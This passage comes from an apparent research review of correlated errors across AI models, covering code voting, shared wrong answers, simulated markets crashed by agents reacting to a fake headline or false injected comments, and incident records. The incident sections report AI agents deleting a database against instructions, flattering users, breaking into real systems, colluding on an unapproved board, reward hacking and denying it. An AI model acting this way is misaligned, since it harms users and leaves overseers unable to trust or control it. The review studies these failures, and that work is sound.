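The experiment used one specification and ran each combination of agent, model and language once. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) was broader, with 224 programming-contest problems and 12 mostly small or older models. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement expected if programs failed independently. Groups of three achieved 43% of the expected improvement and groups of five 44%. The share of problems solved completely rose only from 88% for single programs to 90% for groups of three and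 91% for groups of five.

Varying the model helped most. Three programs by the same model achieved 27% of the promised gain, compared with 44% for programs from a mix of models. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Here too, no combination beat the best single model. GPT-OSS solved 98% alone, and the best pairing, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, solved 97%.

Their independent baseline treats every test within a group as equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from the effect Eckhardt and Lee described, which is not peculiar to AI. When Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 of the faulty programs, they found that failures that looked different often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on totals such as the size of a grid and ignored how its contents were arranged.

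### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the published answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's. When both models in a pair got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

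Models from the same company agreed more, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Agreement also rose with accuracy. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted, two HELM models of average accuracy choose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

Models from different companies do not necessarily make different mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two models, but such close agreement is hard to explain unless they are related.

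In the same study, 20 language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. If 20 firms each ranked the applicants at random and interviewed the top quarter, 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen model to rank them, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a simulated job market, firms using language models hired the worst people when they all used the same model, as the theory of monoculture predicts. But firms did best with the newest models. These resemble each other more than randomly chosen models do, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

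The results above cover models up to about the end of 2024. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten sets of questions. They ranked pairs of models by how differently they write, measured by how well their answers to open-ended prompts compress together. Texts with common patterns compress better as a pair. On a scale of shared wrong answers where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 and the pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.086. A buyer could use this method as a cheap way to look for a more independent second model, although Tieman and Markou have not tested whether groups chosen this way perform better.

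*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) seems to find far stronger correlation, but its measure needs careful interpretation. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 across the three pairs. Some of the events might have been in the models' training data, so Spiro flagged the 27% of questions that all three answered correctly with near certainty. Without those questions, the average correlation was 0.78, slightly higher than with them. This filter misses any question whose answer only one or two of the models had learned in training.

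The larger problem is that Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and every model faces the same outcome. If two forecasters picked unrelated random numbers, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, for events that happen 40% of the time, their errors would still be highly correlated. The outcomes have a variance of 0.24 and the random numbers add 0.04, which gives a correlation of 0.24/0.28, or 0.86. The correlation of 0.78 therefore doesn't show by itself that the models reason in similar ways, but it does show that averaging the three forecasts would remove little of the error.

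### Running the same model again

For many firms, the cheapest option is to run one model several times and take the most common answer. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, a paper from the company Lyzr, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) assume that separate runs err independently because each starts from a different random seed. Under that assumption, if each run is wrong 5% of the time, the majority of five runs is wrong only 0.116% of the time. They report 3.4 errors per million, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma, using up to 13 runs drawn from several companies' models.

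According to an appendix, the error rates come from the formula for independent events. For 13 runs, that formula gives about 1.0 per million, but the reported figure is 3.4, which is the target rate.

The correlations that Patel and colleagues measured contradict the assumption. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between runs of one model, 0.18 after they increased the randomness of its answers, and 0.08 between models from different families. Their formula for correlated errors limits the error rate to roughly the correlation times the error rate of a single run. With a correlation of 0.08 and a single-run error rate of 5%, this limit is 4,000 errors per million, over a thousand times the claimed rate. Solving the same formula correctly for 13 runs shows that their method can tolerate a correlation of only about 0.00005. They state a limit of 0.99 because of an algebra mistake.

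The 4,000 is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that correlated runs either all fail together or fail independently. Voting among several models would probably still remove most of the single model's errors, but it would not make errors as rare as manufacturing defects.

Errors can be much more correlated than this among agents that use tools. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, two agents running on the same model mostly failed the same tasks, with an error correlation of about 0.92. A second run by the same model would have caught very few of those failures.

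### Buying from another company

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that using leading models from different companies doesn't necessarily reduce shared errors. The study used language models as judges that pick the better of two answers, a common way to check other models' work. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between several of Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller one with openly available weights.

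| Pair | Task | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents on one model (*Agent Behavioral Contracts II*) | Agent tasks | 0.92 |
| Repeated runs of one model (Patel and colleagues) | Business documents and support tickets | 0.42, or 0.18 with more randomness |
| Different Gemini models (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | Judging answers | 0.40 |
| Leading models from different companies (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | Judging answers | 0.42 |
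| Small models from different companies (Patel and colleagues) | Business documents and support tickets | 0.08 |
| A leading model and an open-weight one (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | Judging answers | 0.07 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the tasks differ, and the 0.08 comes from a company promoting its own method. Still, whether models come from the same company is a poor guide to whether their errors are independent. The six leading judges in the study had an average correlation of 0.44, so by the formula for equivalent independent decisions, they are worth only about 1.9 independent judges.

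An open-weight model can be valuable as a second judge even if it is less accurate. The leading judges were wrong about 11% of the time. If the errors of two of them have a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong on about 5.3% of cases. If the second judge is instead an open-weight model that is wrong 20% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.07, both are wrong on about 3.1% of cases. However, the judges then disagree on about 25% of cases instead of 11%, and a person has to settle those.

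A wrong answer can seem reliable because a model repeats it or because a rival company's model agrees. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a small test of four models on 46 graduate-level science questions, six of which all four got wrong. GPT-4.1 and the Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong option, and each model usually repeated its wrong answer when asked again. With only about 12 shared errors per pair of models, the match between companies was not statistically significant, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

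### Better models fail together less often

Most of these figures describe what happens when models are wrong and leave out how often that is. Better models are wrong less often, so their failures can become more alike while failures of two models at once become rarer. The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Older pair | Newer pair |
|---|---|---|
| Each model is wrong | 30% | 5% |
| Both are wrong | 15% | 3% |
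| Both choose the same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 50% | 80% |
| Both choose the same wrong answer, out of all questions | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Error correlation | 0.29 | 0.58 |

The newer pair makes a third as many shared mistakes as the older pair, a difference that a customer would notice. Someone who saw only the third or the last row would conclude that models are converging.

Eckhardt and Lee's theory suggests why this may be normal. As models improve, they stop failing on easy questions first, so their remaining mistakes are mostly on hard ones, where other good models also fail. Some of those questions may also have a wrong answer in the key, in which case two models that both answer correctly would be counted as sharing an error. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences in difficulty and treats all wrong answers alike, even though some are closer to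 correct than others.

Nogueira and colleagues found the reverse trend, with stronger models sharing fewer failures with other models, relative to chance, than weaker ones did. They tested programs rather than multiple-choice answers, and counted whether two programs failed the same tests, not whether they gave the same wrong output. Tieman and Markou's measure combines both kinds of similarity, so it can't settle the disagreement. When the task is judging answers, accuracy doesn't seem to fully explain the shared errors. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading judges lost most of their advantage in accuracy, yet their errors still had a correlation of 0.41.

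The objection is right about the average, and a firm should prefer the newer pair for any fixed set of decisions. But the second model in the newer pair adds less protection than it seems to, because it repeats 60% of the first model's errors, compared with 50% in the older pair. Firms also rarely keep the set of decisions fixed. If the retailer responds to better models by automating ten times as many decisions, joint errors rise from 1,500 a day (15% of 10,000) to 3,000 (3% of 100,000). Joint failures may also become less frequent without becoming smaller.

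### One model on many different questions

Most of these experiments measured whether different programs err on the same input. A refund program's daily loss depends instead on whether errors on different claims happen together.

In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that one model tends to get right or wrong together. He detected none when he drew each answer independently. Groups did appear when every question in one pass through the test shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. Across 24 models, the largest remaining pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mostly from one very small model.

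This is partly reassuring for a firm, because one model's ordinary lapses may average out across different cases, much as the refund example assumed. Errors caused by a shared prompt are the exception, and a business often uses one prompt for every decision for months.

Shared weaknesses can also cause clustered errors when similar cases arrive together. Eckhardt and Lee assume that inputs arrive independently from an unchanging mix. Knight and Leveson drew theirs at random, as did Ron and colleagues. In those conditions, a flaw that affects 419 inputs in a million would spoil about four of the retailer's 10,000 claims each day, at a daily cost of about $200. But if a new type of product brought in thousands of claims of the affected kind in one week, the same flaw would spoil thousands. Zillow's homes were hard to price in the same months because they were all in the same market. None of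 the experiments included such a change in the mix of inputs, so they can't show how much larger the losses would be when it happened.

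## Experiments with many AI agents acting in one market

Models that give the same wrong answers on a test can cause a large loss in a market only if their errors lead to orders in the same direction at about the same time, and those orders are big enough to move the price. If a hundred agents all sell the same company's shares within a few minutes, each sale lowers the price that the next seller gets. Other traders would barely notice if the agents instead misjudged a hundred different companies' shares, some too high and some too low.

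A market can produce sensible prices even when its traders are naive. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that this assumes the traders' errors are independent, which may not hold for agents running on the same model. Researchers have begun to test this assumption by letting AI agents trade in simulated markets, where the experimenter knows the asset's true value.

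### When AI traders keep the price right

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a market in one asset over 100 rounds. The asset's true value started at $100, rose to $120 a third of the way through and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Some traders placed random orders. The others ran on a language model that received the price, its recent history, the trader's own cash and shares, and a slightly noisy estimate of the true value. Excess buying raised the price, and excess selling lowered it. The researchers raised the share of AI traders from none to all, using one model at a time.

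The higher the proportion of AI traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value. With AI traders only, the average gap was about $1.30 when they ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.70 on Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model with the smallest gap also bought or sold the most shares for each dollar of mispricing. The agents behaved alike, but their estimate of the value was roughly correct, so their similar trades corrected the price faster.

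In further runs, every agent also read the same eight market comments each round. When the comments mixed good and bad news, AI traders still kept the price closer to the true value than random traders did. When all eight comments claimed that the estimate was 25–30% too high and told agents to trade on a lower figure, the average gap between the price and the true value grew with the share of AI traders, until it was five to seven times the gap in a market of random traders alone. For example, when the true value jumped to $120, an agent that applied the discount would put it somewhere between $84 and $96, and would sell at $100 when it should have bought. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the comments were mixed, but only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did so when the comments were false.

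The experiment compares true and false information that all the agents share. No run gave each agent different mistaken comments, whose effects might have cancelled out, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from sharing the same information. Even with the mixed comments, AI traders steadied only the average, and price swings grew as their share rose.

The claim in the paper's title rests on a separate test, in which seven models each chose orders in 64 invented situations. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's orders explained by the gap between price and value, then measured how closely the remainders matched. The remainders matched more closely for pairs of models with higher scores on general tests, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. Averaging across models, however many, would remove at most about half of the variance in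 the remainder.

That remainder isn't necessarily error, because recent price trends and analysts' opinions also varied between situations, and sensible traders might respond to those in similar ways. Agreement between different models also couldn't affect the simulated markets, because all the AI traders in a run used the same model. The idea that better models make a market riskier is still a conjecture. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the wrong direction most often on the false comments, but those comments increased price swings the least in its markets.

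### From a fake headline to a crash

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how models trade, then fed those decisions into a simulated market. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash to make 324 decisions each about a holding of 300 shares. The situations differed in how far the price had moved in five minutes, whether the holding was losing money, and whether there was an unsourced headline about regulators investigating the company's accounts. With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini always sold and Luna sold 77% of the time, and every sale was of all or nearly all the shares. Without it, Luna never traded, DeepSeek usually sold after a large fall if the holding was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought and sometimes sold.

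The simulated market ran for an hour and traded an asset that was always worth $100. Ordinary traders bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100. Up to 800 agents held 300 shares each, decided every four minutes, and bought or sold with the measured probabilities. At minute ten, the fake headline reached about 14 in 15 of the agents.

Wang and Saxena count a fall of at least 5% within the hour as a flash crash, a term for sudden falls like that of US share prices in 2010. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. The rate rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Rates for the other two models were within eight percentage points of these.

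Much of this threshold follows from the sizes that Wang and Saxena chose. If agents sell R shares a second, the price falls until the ordinary traders buy as fast as the agents sell, which happens at

fall in dollars = R / 80

In a trial without agents, one large seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulation gave $2.60. When 400 agents react to the headline, they sell about 112,000 shares in four minutes, or 467 a second, and the formula gives a fall of about $5.80. The simulated fall was deeper, 9.6% on average, because the orders arrive in lumps and the market gets up to five times thinner as prices swing more. For 200 agents the formula gives $2.90. When Wang and Saxena switched the thinning off, no run with that many agents crashed. The threshold rises with the size of the market. In a market five times as deep, 1,500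 agents crashed the price every time.

Randomness in the agents' choices gave no protection. Each Luna agent had an independent 23% chance of ignoring the headline, but across several hundred agents, about 77% reliably sold. Mixing the three models didn't help either, because all three sold on the headline, and 200 mixed agents crashed the market in 92% of runs. Spreading out the orders worked better. When each agent decided on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, though 600 did in 97%.

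All three models also sold everything after reading a real hoax, the fake press release that cut $2.2 billion from the market value of the US company Emulex in 16 minutes in 2000. In response to a false tweet sent from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013, Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the text named Barack Obama and in 96% when it said "the President". Most replies without a sale mentioned the hack or called the item a hoax. Remembering an old hoax from training data would not help a model recognize a new one.

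Some agents deepened price falls that they had not started. The large sale that lowered the price by 2.6% on its own led to a flash crash in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, which sold as the price fell and so pushed it down further. Adding 400 of these agents deepened a 9.2% crash, about the size of the one in 2010, to 17.3%. Luna's agents, which ignored price changes, did not deepen the falls. The DeepSeek agents' readiness to sell after larger falls fits Nagaraj and Lee's conjecture that the response multiplier grows in bad conditions, although these agents reacted to prices and could not see one another.

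### Limits that worked and a pause that did not

US exchanges pause trading in a large company's shares when the price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band set 5% above and below its average over the previous five minutes. In 300 runs with the fake headline and 200 or 400 agents, the price never triggered a pause. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average fell along with the price.

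Wang and Saxena also tested controls outside the language model. An order freeze stops new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and caps its holdings at 300 shares. A source check lets agents act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 agents that trade as DeepSeek did.

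| Control | Fake headline | One large sale | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no control | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

In all 15 versions of the market that Wang and Saxena tried, the freeze and the loss limit together kept every fall within 1.1 percentage points of the fall without agents. But agents' ordinary trades can set off the freeze. In a calm hour, it interrupted 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times.

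A loss limit has to stop the agent without selling its shares. Wang and Saxena instead used stop-loss orders, which automatically sell a holding once it has lost 3%. The price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, as each wave of sales pushed more agents past their own limits. Such an order can make sense for one investor, but it caused the worst falls in the study when every agent had one.

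US brokers must already have automatic limits of the kind Knight lacked. Wang and Saxena examined the published code of seven academic trading agents and found no loss or position limit outside the language model in any of them. But none of the seven could send orders to a broker, so a firm that deployed one would have to write the code to send orders and could put the limits there.

### Agents that ignored the crowd

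These crashes seem hard to reconcile with *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, in which Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) found AI agents less inclined to herd than people. They repeated a laboratory study of 32 finance professionals in London, with four language models in place of the participants. The traded asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each sees the price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A trader joins a cascade by making the same trade regardless of the signal.

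In one version of the experiment, where following one's own signal was always best, AI agents did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In another version, where copying earlier traders was sometimes profitable, agents followed their own signal in 97% of decisions and the professionals in 51%. Agents joined cascades in 9% of decisions in the first version and none in the second, while the professionals did so in 19% and 12%.

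The agents avoided herding partly by ignoring useful evidence from the price. In one round, a run of sales had brought the price down to 15.52. An agent with a bad signal valued the asset at 30, the value its signal alone implied, and bought it. A trader who also treated the price as evidence would have valued it at about 7. All the cascades that agents joined went against the crowd in this way.

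Hansen and Lee report that agents could be led to herd when guided to maximise profit. The guidance told agents, round by round, when following the herd was the best choice. In the version where copying others can be profitable, agents given this guidance herded in 47% of decisions, up from none, and relied on their own signal in 19%, down from 97%. Their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. Telling the agents they were professional traders trained to maximise their firm's profits barely changed their behaviour. A firm that tuned its agents for profit might end up with agents that herd, but the experiment shows this only for agents that were told when to herd.

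Hansen and Lee also changed the colours of the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then traded the wrong way in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved much as before. If every trader in a market had run on the older model, they would all have made this mistake together.

This experiment differs from the simulated crashes mainly in where the agents got their information. Hansen and Lee gave every agent its own signal, and Wang and Saxena gave almost every agent the same headline. Suppose 100 agents always act on a signal that is right 70% of the time. If each gets an independent signal, the chance that more than half are wrong is about one in 110,000. If they all get the same signal, all 100 are wrong 30% of the time. Always acting on the signal makes a shared one more dangerous, and *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that AI agents'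 trades follow their stated expectations more closely than people's do.

### A common model, and sight of one another

Agents running on the same model can also make the same trades when they work alone. In *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms*, Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 agents on live share prices for seven trading days in October 2026, each with a practice account of $100,000. Four models each supplied five groups of ten agents. One group from each model worked in isolation, and agents in the other groups read one another's posts or notes. All 50 agents on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated Opus agents bought at the same price in the same second.

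Communication increased the similarity between agents' holdings for two of the four models. Excluding an index fund that all agents could buy, pairs of isolated DeepSeek agents held 14% of their money in the same shares, compared with 30–40% in the groups that communicated. For Grok, the share was 8% in isolation and 20–44% on message boards. Each morning, a queue unrelated to the agents' past behaviour determined whether one agent could see another's latest post. Seeing the post made an agent about 7 percentage points more likely to reuse its wording but had no detectable effect on that morning's trades.

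Trading rules spread more slowly, over one to four trading days. On one board, all ten Opus agents adopted a rule to sell half of a chip-industry fund if it lagged the market by more than 2% during a day while other sectors rose. Such a rule could make the whole group sell at once. Fayaz and colleagues had only one group for each combination of model and channel, so chance may explain some of the differences. Practice orders also do not move prices, so the study measured how similar the agents' positions were but not the damage that similar positions can do.

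Agents can also bring about a collapse without copying one another or misreading anything. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) simulated a bank with 15 depositors, all running on the same model. In each of 12 rounds, a depositor could stay or withdraw, seeing only the bank's overall condition from the previous round. The bank could survive if enough of them stayed, but it had to sell assets at a discount to pay those who left. It failed in 77% of runs across seven models, and in 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members had to give notice before leaving.

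Fu and colleagues chose the bank's finances so that either outcome was possible, so 77% is not a forecast for real banks. They also had no human depositors for comparison. Each agent stated a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used it to decide at random whether the agent withdrew. A depositor that stated 5% in every round would have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point, so the method may turn mild caution into a run. The kind of AI also matters. In an experiment described by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025), agents using Q-learning, a method that learns by trial and error, tended to exit early, while language models coped.

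Using several different models does not guarantee a steadier market. In *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026), six agents forecast a price over 50 periods. Each period's price was the average forecast plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. The fair price is 60, but if everyone forecasts 100, the price comes out at about 98, so a shared mistake produces a price close to the forecast. Some models held the price near 60 and others produced bubbles. From an identical start, mixed markets sometimes stayed steady and sometimes formed repeated bubbles, because capable models began to follow the trend when others did. An earlier experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), found prices close to fair value in both single-model and mixed markets, so the result depends on the models and the rules of the market.

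| Experiment | Model | Information | Sight of other agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and Lee | One per market | Separate signals | Price and past trades | Less herding than people |
| Ross and colleagues, mixed comments | One per market | Shared, broadly accurate | Price only | Price closer to true value |
| Ross and colleagues, false comments | One per market | Shared and false | Price only | Errors 5–7 times larger |
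| Wang and Saxena | One, or three mixed | Shared fake headline | Price only | Crash in most runs from 200 agents |
| Fu and colleagues | One per bank | Shared view of the bank | Total only | Bank fails in 77% of runs |
| Fayaz and colleagues | One per group | Same tools and live market | Posts or notes, in four of five groups | Similar holdings, no effect on prices |

### How far the simulations carry over

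The simulations are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size. Real markets have many assets, and traders who may rush in to buy a bargain or stay away in a panic. Wang and Saxena calculate that the 1,500 agents in their deeper market equal about 1% of the agent-run accounts that the brokerage Robinhood reported in September 2026. The comparison holds only if all 1,500 trade the same share on one model's decisions. None of these experiments measured how many real accounts hold the same share, read the same news feed and act within the same few minutes. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 tests of complete trading systems, of which only 47 explicitly included trading costs.

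False news made Emulex's price fall long before language models existed, so such a crash doesn't require AI agents. The headline experiment had no human traders for comparison, so it can't show that replacing people with agents would make a crash more likely. Evidence from other designs is mixed. Hansen and Lee's agents herded less than professionals, while *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that prices settled less well in auctions among AI agents than in auctions among people.

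Outside finance, there is little evidence beyond argument. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes scenarios in which interacting agents might destabilise an electricity grid or gradually create a system of social scoring in welfare. Ross and colleagues, also without data, describe a similar danger in US medical billing, where hospitals' agents could inflate claims together while insurers' agents deny them together. Wang and Saxena rated agents in seven fields on six features that make a compromised agent more harmful, such as irreversible actions and close links to other actors. Only trading rated high on all six. The ratings are their own judgment, but they suggest that markets are an unusually severe test for agents.

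The retailer's refund errors are a milder case because they don't cause one another. That could change if customers found a phrase that made the software approve any claim and posted it online, because each successful claim would then attract more.

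## Incident records from AI agents and other widely shared software

As of early December 2026, a search had found no large loss outside simulated markets from one flaw repeated across many AI agents. The search covered the published summaries of two incident databases, press accounts of insurance claims and lawsuits, a collection of users' complaints, and AI companies' own disclosures. It did not go through the databases entry by entry, and it could not have found losses that firms kept private.

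To qualify, a loss would have to reach tens of millions of dollars and result from many agents, or many runs of one agent, making the same mistake. Several recorded events meet part of this description.

### Single accidents, and large losses with other causes

In July 2025 an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the software investor Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives, which Lemkin later recovered. The accident affected only one customer, but Replit's agents could alter live databases for other customers too, so those customers were exposed to the same flaw. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones.

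In a similar single case from March 2026, an internal AI agent at Meta reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who were not authorized to see it. A round-up by the AI Incident Database (2026), which volunteers and researchers compile from public reports, lists the case.

Users report many more accidents than reach the news. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from programmers' forums and similar sites. About 79% describe no real damage or a recoverable loss, and 121 reports, or 3.4%, describe irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports. An AI model sorted them by type of misbehaviour and severity, so twenty users who ran into the same flaw in one model would look like twenty separate accidents.

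The largest AI-related payments had causes other than agent errors. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, to settle a copyright lawsuit. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) describes this as the largest copyright settlement in history. One way of collecting books created a liability for every book, much as a shared flaw would, but people chose that method and no agent made a mistake. Fraud caused other large losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the engineering firm Arup lost £20 million in 2024 after criminals deceived an employee with a fake video call.

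### One cause that reached many users or runs

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used each week. The updated model flattered users and praised bad ideas. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had limited flattery. By 27 April staff had changed the model's standing instructions in response, and the next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

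Nobody has estimated any losses from OpenAI's update, but it was a common shock because every user received the same tilt toward flattery in the same week. Each reply could look reasonable to the person reading it. OpenAI had first tried the update on a small group of users. The results looked good because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people like flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the quantitative results.

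All of a model's users can also lose access to it at once. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Customers got them back on 1 July. Losing access does a different kind of damage from an error. If the retailer's refund software had depended on one of those models and no substitute had worked, the retailer would have needed about 42 clerks at short notice, at a total of $10,000 a day. Over 19 days that is $190,000, compared with $500,000 for a single day on which the software gets every refund wrong. The retailer would also have known about the problem immediately.

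In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, on four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A mistake in a test setup affects every run that uses it, and a model that tends to ignore warning signs can do so in run after run. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of runs in which a connected model did no harm.

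The event closest to a flaw repeated across many agents happened in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, alleging that during testing about 700 of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The suit cites 17,600 actions over two and a half days and seeks civil penalties and stronger safeguards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). The court has not ruled on the allegations.

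Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a larger number of agents, roughly 1,200, though the two figures may count different things. The agents should have been working in isolation, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board and looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer of a security test. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were involved. The event is weak evidence about financial losses because the agents were taking a test rather than doing a customer's work, and neither account estimates the damage in money.

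### A cheating rate that comes with the model

Trying to fool a scorer is a form of reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check without doing the job properly. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models reward hack. Each model works through 25 scenarios, and its score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted 9,100 MB of files that another team was still using.

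| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Every firm that builds its agents on Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on that model's tendency to cheat. The developer's name is a poor guide to a model's cheating rate, since the rates for Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. Small differences between models mean little because the uncertainty is wide, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan chose the scenarios, so a firm with different tasks could see quite different rates.

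An average over scenarios doesn't show whether the cheating is concentrated in some of them. A score of about 63% would fit a model that cheats in 63% of runs of every scenario, or one that always cheats in about 16 of the 25 scenarios and almost never in the other nine. The difference matters to a firm with a thousand agents doing one kind of work, because about 630 of them would cheat in the first case, while either all or hardly any would in the second, depending on the work.

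Some faults occur across companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on security tasks, and all five cheated. Most also denied cheating when asked, so a firm could not rely on questioning its agents to find the problem.

How often a model's agents cheat also depends on what they see other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six leading models. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. In experiments with agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again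 on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a cheating agent had three neighbours and each had a 44% chance of copying it, it would spread the cheating to 1.3 of them on average, enough for the cheating to keep spreading. The true chance per neighbour may be lower, since some agents that copied may have had several cheating neighbours. Vaid measured cheating on tests, so the financial loss from such an outbreak is still unknown.

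### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

The best-measured case of one flaw reaching many organisations did not involve AI agents. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. Between software releases, the company sends out small files that describe newly discovered methods of attack. It sent one to its customers' Windows computers at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024.

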